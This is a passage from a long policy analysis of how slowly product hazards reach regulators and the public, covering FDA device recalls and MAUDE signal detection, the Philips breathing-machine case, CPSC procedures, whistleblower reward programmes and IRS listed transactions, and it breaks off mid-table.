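The FDA must approve the highest-risk devices before they can be sold, so researchers can follow them from a known date. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) did this for 193 devices approved between January 2014 and December 2023, in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*. By July 2025, 68 of the devices (35.2%) had had a serious recall, and 20 (10.4%) had had at least one class I recall, the most serious kind. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that the median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. Manufacturers usually start recalls, and they started all 3,934 device recalls that GAO (2025) counted for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, so the FDA's own notice may come a little later.

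Right truncation affects this median because the newest devices had been approved for only 19 months by July 2025. Both the median and the 35.2% will probably rise with longer follow-up.

In most of the recalls (71.7%), the cause dated from before approval, so the fault was present from the first sale. Design problems were the most common reason for recall. The main clinical studies had followed patients for a median of only 6 to 9 months, too short to reveal a part that wears out after two years. The cohort can't show how the 2.6 years divide between waiting for the fault to appear, for the firm to report it, and for someone to decide on a recall. Linking each recalled device to its MAUDE reports would be a good way to find out.

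Mooghali and colleagues found few ways to predict which devices would fail. Serious recalls were more common among devices that support or sustain life (46.7% against 30.1%) and among devices that the FDA had approved on condition of a further study (40.0% against 22.6%). As with cancer drugs, though, the FDA may have asked for studies of the devices it already had doubts about.

Delays were shorter in other cohorts. ACSH's *Recalling Medical Devices* reports that firms recalled 97 (26.0%) of an earlier group of approved devices, with a median of 1.9 years to the first recall. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found 43 recalls among 903 devices that use AI, after a median of 458 days. Many of the AI devices are recent, though, so right truncation may explain much of the difference.

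### Finding a signal among the reports

Someone at the FDA still has to notice that a device has too many reports of one kind. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is a simple way to check. It compares the share of a device's reports that name a given event with the same share for other devices.

| | Reports that name the event | Other reports | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device in question | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
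| Other devices | c = 200 | d = 19,800 | 20,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.03 / 0.01 = 3

The event takes up three times as large a share of this device's reports as it does elsewhere. To check whether chance could explain that, an analyst can calculate the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

SE = √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)) ≈ 0.193

The 95% confidence interval is 3 × e^(±1.96 × 0.193), or about 2.1 to 4.4. It excludes 1, so the device deserves a closer look.

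Earlier in the device's life, the FDA might have had only 100 reports on it, 3 of which named the event. The ratio would still be 3, but the interval would run from just under 1 to about 9, and an analyst who checks thousands of combinations of devices and events will see many such results by chance. Waiting for more reports makes the signal clearer, but the device stays in use in the meantime.

The PRR also isn't a measure of risk. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* points out that MAUDE doesn't record how many devices are in use. Nobody can therefore calculate a rate per patient from it. Suppose a harmless alarm fault had produced 500 of the 1,000 reports. If the manufacturer had fixed it, the PRR would have doubled to 6, because the same 30 events would have been 6% of the remaining 500 reports.

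Reporting behaviour can distort the ratio even more. In each row below, the other devices stay at 200 reports in 20,000.

| What happens | Device's reports | PRR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete, prompt reporting | 30 of 1,000 | 3.0 |
| The firm leaves out half of its reports, whatever they concern | 15 of 500 | 3.0 |
| The firm leaves out 20 of the 30 reports of the event | 10 of 980 | 1.0 |
| A late batch adds 2,000 reports of a different fault | 30 of 3,000 | 1.0 |
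| News coverage prompts 60 extra reports of the event | 90 of 1,060 | 8.5 |

Uniform under-reporting makes the ratio less precise but otherwise does it little harm. Selective under-reporting can erase the signal. A late batch of reports about other events can also erase it, which is a real risk because a single glucose monitor can generate some 42,000 reports in a month. If the late batch is about the event itself, the signal appears when the batch arrives, perhaps a year after the harm. An analyst can see this afterwards by sorting reports by event date, but that doesn't help patients in the meantime.

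Once a device is in the news, patients and doctors report problems they would previously have ignored, which raises the PRR even though the device is no worse. One precaution is to calculate the ratio using only reports that arrived before the first news story or warning.

*Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* shows how hard adverse event reports can be to interpret. These catheters treat an irregular heartbeat by destroying small areas of heart tissue with electric pulses. The paper attributed 6,915 MAUDE reports to four competing systems. For one of them, Varipulse, 30.8% of the reports described a life-threatening outcome, compared with 2.4% for the other three combined, which gives a PRR of nearly 13. But 1.0% of the Varipulse reports were deaths, compared with 3.2% for Farapulse. Varipulse may cause more serious complications that patients survive, or its maker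 may tick the life-threatening box more readily. Someone has to read the reports to find out which, because the PRR would be high in either case.

Everhart and colleagues would prefer a system that doesn't depend on reports. If hospitals and insurers recorded each device's unique identifier, researchers could count the patients who received a device, which is the missing denominator, and those who later needed treatment. Manufacturers couldn't delay that count.

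### The Philips breathing machines

Philips Respironics sold breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea, whose breathing stops repeatedly at night, and ventilators for people who can't breathe well on their own. The foam inside the machines that muffled their noise could break down, and users could then inhale particles of it or the gases it gave off.

The affected machines went on sale in about 2009. ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* reported in 2023 that complaints about the foam began to reach Philips in 2010, and that the company withheld more than 3,700 of them from the FDA over 11 years. The FDA has said that Philips knew by October 2015 that foam was breaking down. Philips mentioned the problem publicly in April 2021 and announced a recall on 14 June 2021. The notice lag for the earliest machines was therefore about 12 years, including at least five years and eight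 months after Philips knew of the problem.

Reports in MAUDE gave almost no warning before the recall. From 2011 to April 2021 the FDA received only 30 reports that it could link to the foam. It then received more than 69,000 by the end of July 2022, and BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'medical device reports'* noted that the numbers were still climbing a year after the recall. The increase is far too large to be explained by the foam becoming more dangerous. Hardly anyone had connected a cough or a cancer with a bedside machine until the recall, when millions of owners were sent letters about the possible link. The reports are therefore a poor measure of how often the foam caused harm, especially those from before the recall.

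Philips has said that it assessed complaints case by case and learned how significant the problem might be only in early 2021. That defence points to a weakness in the duty to report events, which can depend on the firm's opinion of the hazard, much as the CPSC's rule does. A death during an infusion is plainly an event, but if a customer complains of black specks in a tube, an employee has to judge whether the specks could cause serious injury. If the employee decides they could not, the company does not file a report.

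### Reports that the public couldn't see

Until 2019, some manufacturers could also report large numbers of events without any of them appearing in MAUDE. Under a programme called Alternative Summary Reporting, the FDA let them send periodic summaries of events it considered well understood, instead of a separate report on each one. This spared FDA staff from reading thousands of near-identical reports, but surgeons could remain unaware of events that the FDA understood well.

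Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that MAUDE held 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while manufacturers had sent the FDA nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the summary programme. A surgeon who searched MAUDE would have seen fewer than 1% of these reports, and a PRR calculated from public data would have missed the rest. A shorter deadline for manufacturers would not have helped, because they had met their duty and the FDA already had the information that the public lacked.

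The FDA ended the programme that year and published millions of the old reports. Similar exemptions still exist, according to UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late*, but the summary reports filed under them appear in MAUDE. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study by Zhou and colleagues of all 6,308 summary reports filed from July 2019 to June 2025, which covered 159,503 events. The number filed each year more than doubled, from 808 in 2020 to 1,757 in 2024, and 91% of the events involved the highest-risk class of device.

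Many of these summaries would be little use for finding a signal, since 57% didn't identify any problem with the device or its use. In others, the firm said that the report wasn't a summary or entered "1" as the number of events, so anyone who added up the totals would miss 11,902 events. Zhou and colleagues also found that 55% of the summaries missed the 30-day deadline, compared with 16% of manufacturers' reports in general. The format may explain part of the gap, because a firm that saves up events for a quarterly summary will usually report the oldest ones late.

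The FDA is moving to a new system, AEMS, which should combine its separate databases and publish reports in real time. That would shorten the wait between a report's arrival and its publication, but it wouldn't make manufacturers send reports sooner or describe problems better.

### Shorter deadlines in other countries

The EU gives manufacturers much less time. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, they have 2 days to report a serious public health threat, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. For a death, Canada allows 10 days, Japan 15 days, and China 24 hours.

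If the US cut its deadline for reporting deaths from 30 days to 10, a firm that now reports on the last day would report 20 days sooner. That is about 2% of the 2.6 years that the median recalled device in the high-risk cohort was on the market. If a firm that now takes more than 180 days to report met the existing deadline, the FDA would receive each report at least 150 days sooner. The FDA already has the legal power to punish that firm.

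## Whistleblowers as a second source of reports

When a firm knows of a hazard and ignores its duty to report, an employee who knows can tell the regulator instead. Several countries now protect employees who do this, and some pay them. Most research on whistleblowers concerns financial fraud, and little of it measures delays.

### When an insider's report saves time

An insider's report saves time only if it reaches the regulator before the firm's own. Suppose a firm will report D days after it learns of a hazard, and there is a probability a that an employee will report after w days. If w is less than D, the expected saving is

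a × (D − w).

The penalised consumer product firms took 993 days on average to report. If each firm had a 10% chance of an employee reporting the product after 200 days, the average delay would fall by 79 days. The delay would not change for a firm that reports within 14 days.

The employee also has to understand the hazard. A GM engineer who went to NHTSA in 2005 would probably have reported stalls rather than airbags that failed to open, whereas a Gree executive could have reported fires.

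Finally, a report shortens the delay only if the regulator acts on it, whether it comes from an employee or an outsider. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) describes the case of Harry Markopolos, an outside financial analyst who took evidence of Bernie Madoff's investment fraud to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in May 2000. He reported his concerns five times, but the fraud collapsed only in December 2008.

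### What changes an insider's decision

Looking only at the money, an employee gains from reporting when

qR / (1 + i)ᵀ > rK.

R is the reward, q is the chance of getting it, T is the number of years until payment, and i is the annual discount rate. r is the chance of retaliation, and K is what the employee would lose from it. Reward programs raise R, anonymity lowers r, and legal protection lowers K if an employee who wins a retaliation case gets back pay or the job.

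Suppose an engineer thinks that reporting a harmful product carries an even chance of being fired, which would cost the engineer $450,000. The expected loss is $225,000. At a discount rate of 7%, a 10% chance of a $2 million reward is worth about $95,000 today if the reward comes in 11 years and $163,000 if it comes in three, so neither covers the expected loss. If legal protection halved that loss to $112,500, the three-year reward would cover it, but the 11-year reward still would not.

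Anonymity can make it harder for whistleblowers to get protection from retaliation, because it is hard to prove that an employer punished someone for a report if the employer didn't know who made it. The SEC won't reveal a whistleblower's identity to the company, but some whistleblowers identify themselves to secure this protection, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2021). In a small team, the details of an anonymous report may also show who wrote it.

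An internal hotline sends reports to the firm's managers. It can shorten the harm-to-knowledge interval by getting a technician's observation to someone who can act on it, but the regulator learns of the problem only if the firm reports it. An EU directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to have an internal reporting channel, according to the anti-corruption research centre U4.

Employees who use only an internal channel may have less legal protection. In 2018 the US Supreme Court limited the retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, to people who report to the SEC. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* suggests that the ruling partly explains a rise in tips to the SEC that year.

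Many laws protect whistleblowers but don't reward them. US law protects employees of consumer product firms from retaliation but doesn't give them a share of any penalty. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, does the same for some employees of AI developers. A reward of 10% to 30% of Shimano's $11.5 million penalty would have been $1.15 million to $3.45 million.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

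Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) made the best-known comparison of rewards with protection in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, a manuscript that the Journal of Finance published in 2010. They started with shareholder lawsuits against large US companies from 1996 to 2004, removed those that looked frivolous, and kept 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the fraud. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower.

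In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, and the SEC exposed 7%.

Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are easiest to obtain in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds and 14% of the others. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and the number of layers of management in each industry. But employees exposed only 27 frauds in total, so the health care figure depends on a small number of cases.

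Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, but their sample ends in 2004, and with so few cases even a fairly large effect would be hard to detect.

Employees who came forward often suffered for it. Ten of the 27 hid their identity, or 37%, which fits the paper's other percentages, although its introduction gives 45%. Of the 17 who were publicly named, 14 said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many also had to move to another industry, and often to another town to escape harassment. Three employees received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million under the False Claims Act, but such cases took as long as 10 years. These people had all decided that reporting was worth it, so the consequences for an average employee may be even worse.

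All of this concerns who exposed a fraud, not how long it had been going on.

### Does a whistleblower speed up enforcement?

Call and colleagues compared the timing of cases with and without a whistleblower, using SEC and Justice Department cases about false company accounts. They identified whistleblowers from sources that included 934 employee complaints from 2002 to 2010, which the government has to pass on to the SEC. Regulators began enforcement proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. Discovery tended to be quicker when the whistleblower's tip had started the case. Proceedings tended to last longer when the whistleblower came forward after regulators were already investigating.

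An earlier version, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), covered 1,133 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. Actions with a whistleblower took about 10 months (10.9%) longer in total than those without, which implies that the latter took roughly seven and a half years. Penalties for the firm were also larger by an average of $77 million, and prison sentences were almost 22 months longer.

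A whistleblower's tip can start a case earlier and also make it longer, because the extra evidence gives investigators more to check and prosecutors more to charge. The tip's effect on the notice lag depends on when the regulator tells the public. If a tip starts a case a year sooner but makes it 10 months longer, the public hears a year sooner when the regulator publishes at the start of the case, but only two months sooner when it publishes at the end.

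The comparison includes only cases that led to enforcement, so a tip that regulators wrongly dismissed doesn't count against whistleblowing. Employees may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would lead to large penalties even without a whistleblower. Call and colleagues controlled for the seriousness of each case as far as they could.

### Deterrence and internal reports

Rewards may also prevent some frauds. Since 2011 the SEC has offered whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The effect on fraud is hard to isolate because the programme covered all listed US companies at almost the same time.

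Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud*, used state laws to create a comparison group. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia already had laws under which people could earn rewards for exposing fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. These companies already faced a risk from paid whistleblowers, so the SEC's programme should have changed less for them. Compared with this group, the estimated probability of fraud at the other companies fell by 12% to 22%. Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found a significant fall in financial reporting fraud after the programme began.

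Berger and Lee estimated that probability with the F-score, a formula for detecting signs of manipulation in a company's accounts, so they did not measure proven fraud or the time until someone exposed it. Deterrence can also raise the average lag. Suppose 50 frauds come to light after one year and 50 better-hidden ones after five, for a mean of three years. If the programme prevents 20 of the one-year frauds, the mean rises to 3.5 years, even though there is less fraud.

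*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyses nearly two million internal reports that employees and others made to over 1,000 listed US companies. Of these, 54.9% were about personnel matters such as harassment, 8.1% about workplace safety and 0.7% about accounting.

Companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), which summarises an earlier version of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of internal reporting systems was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. This may be because managers who hear of problems early can fix them before they get worse, or because well-run companies both encourage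 reports and attract fewer lawsuits for other reasons.

Stubben and Welch have data on how long companies took to review reports, but not on how soon regulators or the public heard of a problem. Better internal information doesn't guarantee public notice. Graco and Shimano, for example, both changed their designs several times without reporting the hazard.

### Rewards for tax informants

The IRS generally has to pay 15% to 30% of what it collects if a whistleblower's information contributes substantially to a case with more than $2 million in dispute. For a claim against an individual, that person's income must also exceed $200,000. According to the IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the agency paid whistleblowers $123.5 million on $474.7 million collected that fiscal year. By July 2026, it had paid over $1.4 billion and recovered more than $8 billion since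 2007 (IRS, 2026).

Thomson Reuters' *IRS whistleblower claims processing far too slow, say practitioners* puts the average time from claim to payment at 11.29 years for mandatory whistleblower awards paid in fiscal year 2023. The Whistleblower Office says this fell by 3.7% the next year, which makes it about 10.9 years. Most of the wait comes from the tax case, because the IRS can't pay until the taxpayer has run out of appeals and can no longer claim a refund. Once a claim meets all the conditions for payment, the IRS takes 48 days on average to pay it.

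The IRS can investigate a scheme and warn the public about it long before it pays the person who reported it, so these 11 years aren't a notice lag. But a slow reward is worth less to someone deciding whether to come forward, as it was to the engineer above. The IRS has started to split large claims so that it can pay for the finished parts early, and 89% of awards in 2024 came from split claims. *IRS Whistleblower Office awards more than doubled in FY23*, a post on the blog Don't Mess With Taxes, describes a proposed reform that would add interest if the IRS hasn't paid within a year of collecting all the money, but that wouldn't compensate anyone for the years of appeals.

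The UK used to pay informants far less. Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025) says that HMRC paid about £1 million in rewards in the 2023–24 tax year, with no set formula. In November 2025 HMRC introduced its Strengthened Reward Scheme, modelled on the American one. Under the terms in HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, an informant can get 15% to 30% of the tax collected, excluding penalties and interest, if that tax is at least £1.5 million. A report that brings in £1.5 million could earn between £225,000 and £450,000.

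HMRC doesn't guarantee a reward even then. It won't pay anonymous informants, people who planned the avoidance or anyone whom the law requires to disclose the information. The last exclusion probably covers a promoter who should have disclosed a scheme under DOTAS, though perhaps not the promoter's junior staff. HMRC also tells informants not to look for more evidence, and its form doesn't accept attachments. This may keep informants out of trouble, but it leaves more for officials to find out. HMRC warns that payment could take years, and the reward scheme is less than a year old, so it is too early to know whether rewards make HMRC act sooner.

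### UBS, Hyundai and Kia

The cases behind two of the largest US whistleblower awards show where delays can occur. From 2000 to 2007, the Swiss bank UBS helped American clients hide accounts from the IRS. Bradley Birkenfeld, one of its bankers, complained inside the bank in 2005, resigned that year, and went to the US authorities in 2007.

In the other case, Hyundai and Kia sold cars with engines that could seize up and sometimes catch fire. Hyundai recalled about 470,000 cars in September 2015. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer in South Korea, told NHTSA in August 2016 that the company was not doing enough about the defect.

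| Stage | UBS | Hyundai and Kia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sale or use | 2000 | About 2010 |
| Insider's report to US authorities | 2007 | August 2016 |
| Next public notice | June 2008, through a guilty plea | March 2017, through a wider recall |
| Settlement | February 2009 | November 2020 |
| Award | September 2012 | November 2021 |

In both cases the problem had existed for six or seven years before the insider went to the authorities. The next public notice came within about a year for UBS and about seven months for the engines. At least in these two cases, an earlier report would therefore have saved more time than a faster investigation. The awards took about five years each.

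The insiders were only one source of pressure, however. Kim also went to the South Korean authorities, and the 2015 recall had already drawn attention to the engines, so we can't credit him alone for the 2017 recall. These cases are famous because they succeeded, so we can learn little from them about the typical report.

Birkenfeld received $104 million after serving a prison sentence. Prosecutors said they charged him because he had concealed his own dealings with a wealthy client, and his guilty plea made the scheme public. Hyundai fired Kim in November 2016 and accused him of leaking trade secrets. NHTSA later awarded him more than $24 million. Clifford Chance's *Whistleblowers* notes that US law bars carmakers, suppliers and dealers from retaliating against employees who report defects, but the law probably did little to help Kim, an engineer in South Korea.

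Kim received the first award under a programme that Congress authorised in 2015. It offers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Hyundai and Kia had agreed to penalties of $210 million, including $81 million in cash, and Kim got the maximum 30% of the cash. NHTSA didn't finish writing the programme's detailed rules until December 2024, so for years employees considering whether to report a defect couldn't know exactly how the programme would work.

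### Could rewards make things worse?

A reward that grows with the harm can tempt an insider to wait. If an accountant finds a UK scheme that has cost £500,000 in tax, reporting it now may earn nothing, but reporting it after the loss reaches £1.5 million could earn at least £225,000. In an experiment by Scheetz and Wall, people who knew about the Dodd-Frank rewards seemed more inclined to delay a report. Interviews suggested that some of them were confused about whether the award depended on the size of the fraud or of the sanctions, so clearer rules might help. Waiting is risky, because a colleague could report first and HMRC won't pay for information it may already have.

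Rewards also attract weak tips. Tax Adviser's *Cash for information* warns that the UK scheme could bring in vexatious or opportunistic reports and strain HMRC's capacity to assess them. In the US, some people have sent the IRS hundreds of claims based entirely on public information. The IRS received 5,660 submissions in fiscal year 2024 and made 105 awards. Those awards were mostly for older claims, so the figures don't give a success rate, but the IRS has to read many reports for each one it rewards.

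Dyck and colleagues looked for a similar effect in health care and found a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits there than in other industries. But they counted shareholder lawsuits, not tips, so regulators could still have received many useless reports. The IRS makes claimants for its mandatory awards sign their claims under penalty of perjury, which should discourage malicious tips without putting off honest ones. This requirement also prevents those claimants from staying anonymous to the IRS.

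A further objection is that rewards draw reports away from the firm's own channels, where managers might fix the problem sooner. Stubben and Welch found that accounting concerns made up a smaller share of internal reports after the Dodd-Frank Act, which fits this objection, but a rise in other kinds of report could also have lowered that share.

Some programmes require or encourage employees to report internally. The US car programme generally requires employees to use the company's internal channel first if it has one, with exceptions such as a reasonable fear of retaliation. Under the Justice Department's programme for corporate crime, an employee who reports internally can still qualify for an award by going to the department within 120 days. Mintz's *Whistleblower's Dilemma* (2026) adds that the department treats internal reporting as a reason for a larger award.

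A 120-day wait is short for a complicated fraud but can be long for a dangerous product. If the bottle warmer's engineer had told managers about the thermostat on day 301 and then waited 120 days to tell the regulator, the engineer's report would have arrived on day 421, two months after the company's own.

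## From a report to a public notice

A report that reaches a regulator joins a queue. Officials decide how urgent it is, investigate the product, reach a finding, hear the firm's side, negotiate a remedy and publish a notice. The bottle warmer's regulator took 190 days for these steps, which is faster than the CPSC's goals require.

### How long the CPSC takes

Under the goals that GAO reviewed in its 2020 audit of the CPSC, staff have 85 working days from opening a case to make a "preliminary determination" that a product has a defect that creates a substantial hazard. They then have another 90 working days to agree on a plan with the firm, usually a recall. The two periods add up to 35 weeks, or 245 calendar days. If the warmer's case had used all of that time, the recall would have come on day 605 instead of day 550. The CPSC's average of 209 days in the penalised cases is also within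 the 245 days.

The agency often misses the first goal. In fiscal year 2019 it aimed to make 65% of its preliminary determinations within 85 working days but made only 12.5% in that time, which officials blamed partly on a government shutdown. From 2016 to 2019, 78 of 131 cases (60%) took longer than three months to reach a preliminary determination, and six took more than a year. The 131 cases seem to be those that ended in a recall or other corrective action. If so, they leave out slow cases that were still open, and the true share that took longer than three months is probably higher.

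Some cases need new laboratory work, outside experts or interviews with injured customers. But the CPSC also has a problem with triage. Under its manual, staff should give each new case a tentative hazard rating and finish the safety assessment within two weeks for the most dangerous products and three weeks for the rest. Officials told GAO that managers assign staff using their own experience and workload reports, not these ratings. Experienced managers may choose well, but without a written procedure it is hard to check whether a crib that could suffocate a baby is assigned engineers before a chair that pinches fingers.

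Negotiation can take months because the CPSC has no quick alternative. To order a recall, it must first offer the firm a hearing, and the firm can then challenge the order in court. The CPSC had brought only six such cases since 2010. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven. The product can stay on sale during the case unless a court stops the sales. A firm that knows this can hold out for a cheaper remedy or milder wording.

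### Fast Track

Since 1995, firms willing to recall a product quickly have been able to use the Fast Track programme, in which CPSC staff skip the preliminary determination and go straight to the recall. This saves about four months if the determination would have taken the full 85 working days. Firms also avoid an official finding that their product is a substantial hazard.

Many recalls probably take this route. The CPSC coordinated 259 voluntary recalls in fiscal year 2019 alone, about twice as many as the 131 product defect cases that ended in corrective action over four years. Other recalls involve products that break a specific safety rule, which is easier to prove than a defect. These quicker routes may explain the manufacturers' association's claim that the CPSC announces most recalls within 30 days of a report.

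A simple comparison of Fast Track recalls with other recalls would exaggerate the time saved, because firms are more likely to choose Fast Track when the product's fault is obvious and a remedy is ready. The programme also doesn't help when a firm denies there is a hazard. Even willing firms sometimes send incomplete information, so in 2020 the CPSC was planning an online portal to prompt them for the details the agency needs.

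### The firm's say before the CPSC names it

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies when the CPSC wants to publish information that would let the public identify a product's maker. The agency has to:

1. Send the firm a summary and normally give it at least 15 days to comment.
2. Take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, fair and related to the purposes of the safety laws.
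3. Notify the firm again if it objects and the CPSC intends to publish anyway.

The firm can then ask a federal court to block publication. If the CPSC publishes something inaccurate or misleading, it has to publish a retraction in a way similar to how it published the original. The agency also generally can't release what a firm tells it in the firm's own hazard report unless the firm agrees, the two sides reach a settlement, or the Commission publishes a finding that public health and safety require the release.

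Public Citizen wants Congress to repeal section 6(b). In *Delay and Secrecy*, Gregg (2019) argues for the group that the section gives companies a virtual veto, and that no other federal health and safety regulator faces anything similar. The main example is the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, a sloping sleeper for babies. In May 2018 the CPSC warned parents about "inclined sleep products" without naming any, although it knew of deaths in the Rock 'n Play. Few parents would have known that the phrase described a product they owned.

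The product's name became public because CPSC staff accidentally sent unredacted data to the magazine *Consumer Reports*, which found at least 19 deaths linked to the sleeper. The CPSC and Fisher-Price named the product one day before the magazine published its article in April 2019, and Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million sleepers four days after the article was published. The generic warning had come more than ten months earlier.

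Gregg says section 6(b) was the likely reason for the vague warning, but the 15-day notice period accounts for only a small part of those ten months. The CPSC could have notified Fisher-Price in May 2018, overruled any objection and named the sleeper that summer, unless a court stopped it. The prospect of a dispute may have deterred the agency more than the notice period did.

Another of Gregg's examples, IKEA's Malm dressers, is weaker. The CPSC warned about falling furniture from 2009 but didn't name the dressers until July 2015, when IKEA offered owners free kits to anchor them to a wall. IKEA recalled the dressers in June 2016, after another child died. Section 6(b) can't explain those last 11 months, because the CPSC had already named the dressers publicly.

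The CPSC has to do a lot of paperwork before it discloses information about firms. In 2014 it sent firms 6,639 notices about proposed disclosures, mostly by post, and overruled their claims of inaccuracy 203 times. If someone requests a document that names 20 companies, the agency prepares 20 versions, one for each company, with the other 19 blacked out.

Industry groups say the rule prevents inaccurate announcements that would unfairly damage a company's reputation. A false warning can cost a firm sales that a later retraction won't bring back, and the firm may be able to point out that the injury involved a competitor's product or a model it has already fixed. Gregg replies that when companies have sued, courts have generally found the CPSC's information accurate and fair. That is good evidence about the disputes that went to court, but it leaves out the errors the rule is meant to catch,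 which are those the CPSC corrected after a firm commented.

Another argument for section 6(b) is that firms may report hazards sooner if they know that the CPSC won't immediately publish what they say. If confidentiality persuades one firm in 50 to report after 14 days instead of 993, the average report arrives almost 20 days sooner, which more than makes up for a 15-day wait. If it persuades only one in 100, the average report arrives about 10 days sooner, which doesn't make up for the wait. We don't know the real number. Firms must report hazards whether or not the CPSC keeps their reports confidential, and car makers must report defects without any such protection. The 15-day wait adds no delay if it runs while the firm and the CPSC are still negotiating a recall, but a firm that keeps objecting can add far more than 15 days. Gregg suggests that Congress ask GAO to study how much delay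 the rule causes.

### How far the FDA depends on device makers

GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) also reports who found the problem in 3,934 recalls over five years. Manufacturers found it in 3,788 (96%) and the FDA in 145. The FDA formally requested one recall during that period, and it hasn't ordered a device recall since 1992.

The FDA must find a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death before it can order the firm to stop distributing the device and warn users. It must also offer a hearing before it orders a recall. It has used this power only four times since Congress granted it in 1990, though the threat of an order may still encourage firms to act voluntarily.

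The 96% counts only faults that led to a recall, so it isn't the share of all faulty devices that manufacturers find. It also doesn't measure how promptly they acted. Philips knew about the crumbling foam in its breathing machines for more than five years before it recalled them, and that recall would probably count as identified by the manufacturer.

The figure shows how little the FDA could do if firms became less forthcoming. If manufacturers identified 10% fewer problems, the FDA would have to find about 380 more over five years to make up for it, or roughly three and a half times as many as it does now. It already receives 2 to 4 million adverse event reports a year, or about 12,000 every working day at the midpoint. Officials told GAO that they often lack the staff to review firms' progress reports on recalls or to check in person that users have received the warning. The FDA's inspections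 office had started to hire three more recall staff, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped it from filling the posts.

Even when the FDA finds the problem itself, it usually waits for the firm to act. In 2023 an inspector learned that a blanket for warming hypothermia patients had burned people's skin, and that its manufacturer hadn't reported the burns. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the manufacturer began a recall that December. In November 2022 the FDA asked another firm to remove unapproved diagnostic devices from the market. The firm started its recall nine months later, the same month the FDA sent a formal recall request.

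### Conservation easements and the right to comment

For tax shelters, the right to respond can extend to everyone the notice affects. US law allows landowners to deduct the value of a conservation easement, which is a promise never to develop their land. In a syndicated easement, a promoter sells shares in a partnership that owns land, and the partnership donates an easement that an appraiser has valued very highly. Suppose an investor pays $50,000 for a share and receives a $200,000 deduction. At a tax rate of 37%, the investor saves $74,000 in tax and profits by $24,000, even if the promise gave up little of value.

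The IRS listed these deals on 23 December 2016 in Notice 2017-10. According to an extract quoted by Latham & Watkins, the agency had "become aware" that promoters were selling them. The extract doesn't include the date sales began, which is needed to calculate the notice lag.

The IRS issued the notice without asking for public comment, as it had done for other shelters. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in *Mann Construction* that the agency couldn't list a transaction this way, and the US Tax Court reached the same conclusion about the easement notice in *Green Valley*. A second appeals court agreed in *Green Rock* in 2024. The blog post *Treasury Promulgates Syndicated Easement Listed Transaction Regulations* (2024) describes the courts' reading of the statute as feasible, but not the only feasible one.

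The IRS then started again with a regulation, described in *Syndicated Conservation Easement Transactions as Listed Transactions* (2024). It published a proposal on 8 December 2022, received 26 comments, heard five speakers at a hearing in March 2023 and issued the final version on 8 October 2024. That was 22 months after the proposal and more than seven and a half years after the original notice.

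Congress moved faster, and three weeks after the proposal it ended the deduction for most partnerships that claim more than two and a half times what the partners have invested. The investor above claimed four times the amount invested, so a deal like that would no longer qualify. The final regulation therefore matters mainly for older deals.

Many of those are still in dispute. Two partnerships belonging to the property company EcoVest are defending nearly $163 million in deductions for easements donated in 2020, according to Bloomberg Government's *Partnerships Fight $163 Million in Conservation Easement Denials* (2026). By 2020, investors in such deals had had more than three years of public warning. Another partnership is defending an $84.6 million deduction from 2021 and has asked the Tax Court to invalidate certain Treasury regulations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Partnership Fights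 $31 Million Tax Bill Over Land Easement Claim* (2026).

Micro-captives went through much the same process. A micro-captive is a small insurance company, usually owned by the business it insures or by that business's owners. The business deducts the premiums, and the insurer can choose not to pay tax on them. The arrangement can be ordinary insurance, but businesses can also use it to shelter profits by paying inflated premiums for unlikely risks.

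| Step | Syndicated easements | Micro-captives |
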